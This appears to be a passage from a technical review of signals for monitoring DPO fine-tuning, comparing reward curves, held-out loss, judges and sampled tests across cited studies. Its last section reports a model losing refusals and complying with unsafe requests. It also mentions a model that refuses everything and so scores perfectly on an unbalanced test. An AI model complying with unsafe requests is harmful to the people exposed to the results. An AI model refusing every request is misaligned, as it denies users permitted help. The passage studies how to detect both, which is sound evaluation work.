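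| 0.15 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Airline and retail skills collapsed |

Reward accuracy would have been useless for choosing between these runs, and choosing the one with the wider margin would have meant choosing the collapsed one. Tang found that the sign of the chosen reward was the most useful signal across the 16 combinations. The agent improved in runs where the chosen reward stayed positive and lost skills in runs where it turned negative.

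The margin separates the three runs as well as the chosen reward does, if a developer treats a wide margin as a warning. Both signals follow the amount of training. The collapsed run had the highest learning rate and the lowest beta, and it trained for 50 percent longer than the best run. The chosen reward has the advantage of a natural threshold at zero, but the best run was barely above it, at +0.03. If the rewards are on the usual scale, that means the log-probability of the chosen actions rose by an average of 0.15 nats at a beta of 0.20. The average covers at most 161 pairs, so a slightly different sample could have changed its sign.

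The average score rose only slightly, from 0.338 before DPO to 0.355 after it, or about six more completed tasks out of 375. This was the best of 16 runs on the same tasks that supplied the preference pairs, so luck and familiarity probably account for some of the gain. In the airline and retail tasks, the agent did better than before on 40 and worse on 25. The study covers one model and has no error bars, so it is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is a good reason to investigate if the chosen reward turns negative in a similar agent.

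Other results in this report show that a drop in the likelihood of chosen responses doesn't always predict a worse model. The final Zephyr model had a chosen reward of −4.52, yet its chat scores were better than after one epoch. The effect may depend on how many responses are acceptable. A chat model can become less likely to give the chosen response and still write another good one. An agent that must look up a reservation before canceling it has few correct next actions, so making the chosen action less likely often makes success less likely. The same explanation fits some of the mathematics experiments, where it helped to keep the likelihood of correct solutions from falling.

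### Damage with a steady chosen reward

A steady chosen reward doesn't guarantee that the model is unharmed. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs about company filings, using length-normalized DPO with an added SFT term. Across eight runs with different random seeds, the chosen reward stayed almost flat, while the log-probability of the rejected responses fell by about 14 nats per token. More than 96 percent of the margin came from this fall, which is what a developer would hope to see.

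Yuan tested the model on three tasks with 160 questions each. The model had to find details in a filing (extraction), write a correctly formatted command (tool call), and choose one of five category labels (routing). The table shows the average change in accuracy and in the log-probability of the correct answers.

| Task | Included in the preference pairs | Accuracy change, points | Correct-answer change, nats per token |
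|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | No | −0.6 | −0.15 |
| Tool calls | Yes | −3.5 | −1.04 |
| Routing | No | −30 | −1.47 |

The chosen reward did not reflect the 30-point loss. It is measured only on responses in the preference data, most of which were long analytical answers, whereas the routing task required a bare label. The log-probability of each task's correct answers was more informative, because it ranked the three tasks correctly by accuracy loss. But the loss in accuracy was far from proportional to the drop in log-probability. The correct tool calls lost about 70 percent as much log-probability per token as the correct labels did, but their accuracy fell by less than an eighth as much.

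Numerical precision had a large effect on the margin, which was about 7 in the 4-bit model used for training and about 3 when Yuan measured it with the uncompressed 16-bit base model. A margin threshold from one set-up could be badly wrong in another, even with the same beta and loss.

The study used eight seeds, so its results are more dependable than those from a single run. However, it covers one small model and three narrow tasks, and has no comparison without the SFT term. It shows that serious damage can occur while the chosen reward stays level, but it doesn't show what caused the damage.

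### Held-out loss and an agent's accuracy

A falling likelihood can also be a false alarm. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 vision-language model on examples of an agent answering questions with search tools. They compared several ways of removing or merging unnecessary steps in the examples. They used SFT, not DPO, but held-out SFT loss is the negative average log-probability per token of good responses, so it is close to a chosen log-probability curve.

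In all three edited datasets that were followed closely, held-out loss was lowest around step 600 and then rose. The table compares that point with the end of training, with accuracy averaged over four benchmarks.

| Editing method | Loss at step 600 | Loss at step 1,350 | Accuracy at step 600 | Accuracy at step 1,396 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove dead-end steps | 0.64 | 0.74 | 50.0 | 45.1 |
| Also merge parallel steps | 0.65 | 0.75 | 47.7 | 48.1 |
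| Merge more loosely | 0.65 | 0.75 | 46.9 | 47.6 |

The three loss curves were nearly identical, yet accuracy fell by 5 points in one run and rose slightly in the other two. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should choose checkpoints by task performance. The evidence for this is mixed. Choosing by loss would have found the best checkpoint in the first run and checkpoints less than 1 point below the best in the others. With about 1,100 questions in total, the sampling error of each average is roughly 1.4 points, so the small rises could be noise. There is stronger evidence that the same increase in loss accompanied a clear drop in accuracy in one run and no detectable drop in the other two.

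They tested only four checkpoints from each of these runs because each test required the agent to answer every question by searching. In a later DPO stage, they saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and chose among them by accuracy on a development set rather than held-out loss.

### What behavioral tests can get wrong

Testing a model's responses is more direct than reading its likelihood curves, but the result depends on the judge. Mahadik and colleagues had two judges, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, score the same chat responses. The judges' overall rankings of nine settings had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 for models with at least 1.7B parameters, but −0.27 for the 0.6B model. The small model's responses may differ too little for a judge to rank them consistently. Very small models are therefore poor substitutes for larger ones when testing settings.

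Even strong agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right, because two language-model judges can share a tendency to favor long answers or answers in a certain position. Judges also tend to favor text from models like themselves. Benchmarks can also disagree when they use the same judge. For Llama-3.1-8B, three of the chat benchmarks ranked the nine settings very similarly, while AlpacaEval's ranking had weak negative correlations with theirs (−0.17 to −0.42). Mahadik and colleagues suspect the cause is AlpacaEval's format, in which the judge gives a one-token verdict with no explanation, but they did not test this.

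The choice of test can matter more than the choice of judge. Among the 8B runs, the best learning rate for the fixed-answer benchmarks was ten times the best one for chat. The best settings were mostly similar across chat benchmarks but often conflicted across fixed-answer benchmarks. Such differences are expected because the tests measure different abilities. But no single training curve could have predicted both the chat and the fixed-answer rankings, however well it measured drift or displacement. A developer therefore has to decide which abilities matter before checking whether a signal predicts them.

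Automatic scoring can also make a model look worse than it is. Partway through training, average accuracy on the extraction task was 62 percent under Yuan's strict scoring rule, but 99 percent under a rule that also accepted correct answers in a different form, such as "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Preference training often changes style, and a change in style can look like a loss of ability on a test that requires exact wording. Reading a sample of the failed answers would quickly reveal the problem.

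Compute limits how often developers can test. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, training took 8,454 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100s. Evaluation, including repeated tests during training and scoring by two judges, took 3,395 hours, or 29 percent of the total. Evaluation took nearly twice as long as training for the 0.6B model but about a fifth as long for the 14B model. Calculating the loss on 1,300 held-out pairs takes far less processor time because the model doesn't have to generate anything.

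Sampling is least reliable for detecting rare failures. If 1,000 sampled answers contain none, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A model that answers a million similar requests a day could therefore fail 3,000 times a day. This limit applies only to requests like those in the test. If a failure occurs only with an unusual kind of prompt, a test without such prompts won't find it, however many answers are sampled.

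### How developers choose and report

In recent training reports, developers mostly use benchmark scores to choose DPO settings. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), about a family of open models, compares learning rates, betas and batch sizes by how much each changes average benchmark scores relative to the SFT model. The report warns that scores are comparable only within a table, because its developers used intermediate checkpoints, different versions of the tests, and some judges that differed from those used for the final models.

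*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes models that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and news work. The team chose the mixture of preference data by training on different mixtures and scoring the resulting models on its own evaluation tasks. Each trial needed a training run followed by generation and grading, so the team did much of the search on a smaller model. The best mixture for the small model would have done worse on the large one than a mixture chosen by hand, so the team finished the search on the large model. After the first DPO stage, scores rose by 9 percent on multilingual tasks and 5 percent on reasoning but fell by about 3 percent on both coding and writing.

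Some projects track both the training loss and an evaluation metric. *StageWell* (2026), which presents a dataset for emotional-support conversations, did this during DPO and chose the checkpoint with the best metric if the loss kept falling after the metric stopped improving. The paper held out no data for the DPO stage, so its loss curve came from pairs the model was training on, which is a good reason to give the metric priority.

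Other papers still publish reward curves or rely on them. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) plots the chosen and rejected rewards, the margin and the validation accuracy. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) selected the DPO checkpoint with the widest reward margin. It trained on newly generated responses, and the chosen and rejected ones became almost indistinguishable later in training. Fresh responses avoid part of the problem with fixed pairs, but a wide margin may still mean that the model's responses vary greatly in quality, as in the example of the model that mixes excellent and terrible ones.

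Reports would be more useful for judging these signals if they gave training metrics and behavioral scores for the same checkpoints, including those from failed runs. From the curve of one successful model, readers can't tell whether a failed run would have looked different. Tang's table is small, but it allows that comparison.

### Detecting a loss of refusals

The kinds of evidence differ in how early they are available and how much they cost.

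| Evidence | First available | Extra cost | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHES scores | Before training | One pass over the dataset | Pairs likely to cause displacement | Doesn't show which responses will gain probability |
| Loss, margin and reward accuracy | First steps | Almost none | Set-up errors, memorized rankings | Can improve while responses get worse |
| Chosen log-probability | First steps | Almost none | Displacement, drift | Falls in good runs as well as bad ones |
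| Probe responses | Any checkpoint | Low, no text generation | Gains and losses for known answers | Covers only the chosen wordings |
| Sampled responses | Any checkpoint | Generation and judging | Common changes in behavior | Misses rare failures |

In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the loss would have looked normal. CHES scores and the chosen log-probability could have indicated displacement, but only sampled responses, or probes written to detect it, would have shown that the model was starting to comply with unsafe requests.

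The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell by 41 points, a drop that even a small test would have detected. If a developer tests 100 unsafe prompts at each of two checkpoints and the initial rate is 74 percent, chance alone will rarely produce a difference of more than about 12 points. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take about 3,700 prompts per checkpoint, so a test of that size makes more sense before release than every few hundred steps. Using the same prompts each time would reduce the number needed.

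Refusals also need their own test because developers may treat refusal data differently. Chen, Parker and colleagues add a strong SFT term for tasks with strict factual or formatting requirements, but little or none for refusals of malicious requests, because there are many good ways to refuse. This sensibly avoids training on one exact wording, but it leaves less protection against the fall in likelihood that preceded the lost refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment. Chen, Parker and colleagues' results show no sign of a similar collapse, since scores on safety and values rose by 4.5 percent after the first DPO stage. An average over many safety tests could still hide a fall in one kind of refusal, so it helps to report the refusal rate for each type of request.

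A refusal test needs careful scoring too. If training changes how the model words its refusals, a program that searches for "I can't help with that" will count some refusals as compliance. A judge model can recognize new wordings, but people should check some of its decisions, particularly when a response begins with a warning and then gives the dangerous information. The test should also include harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.
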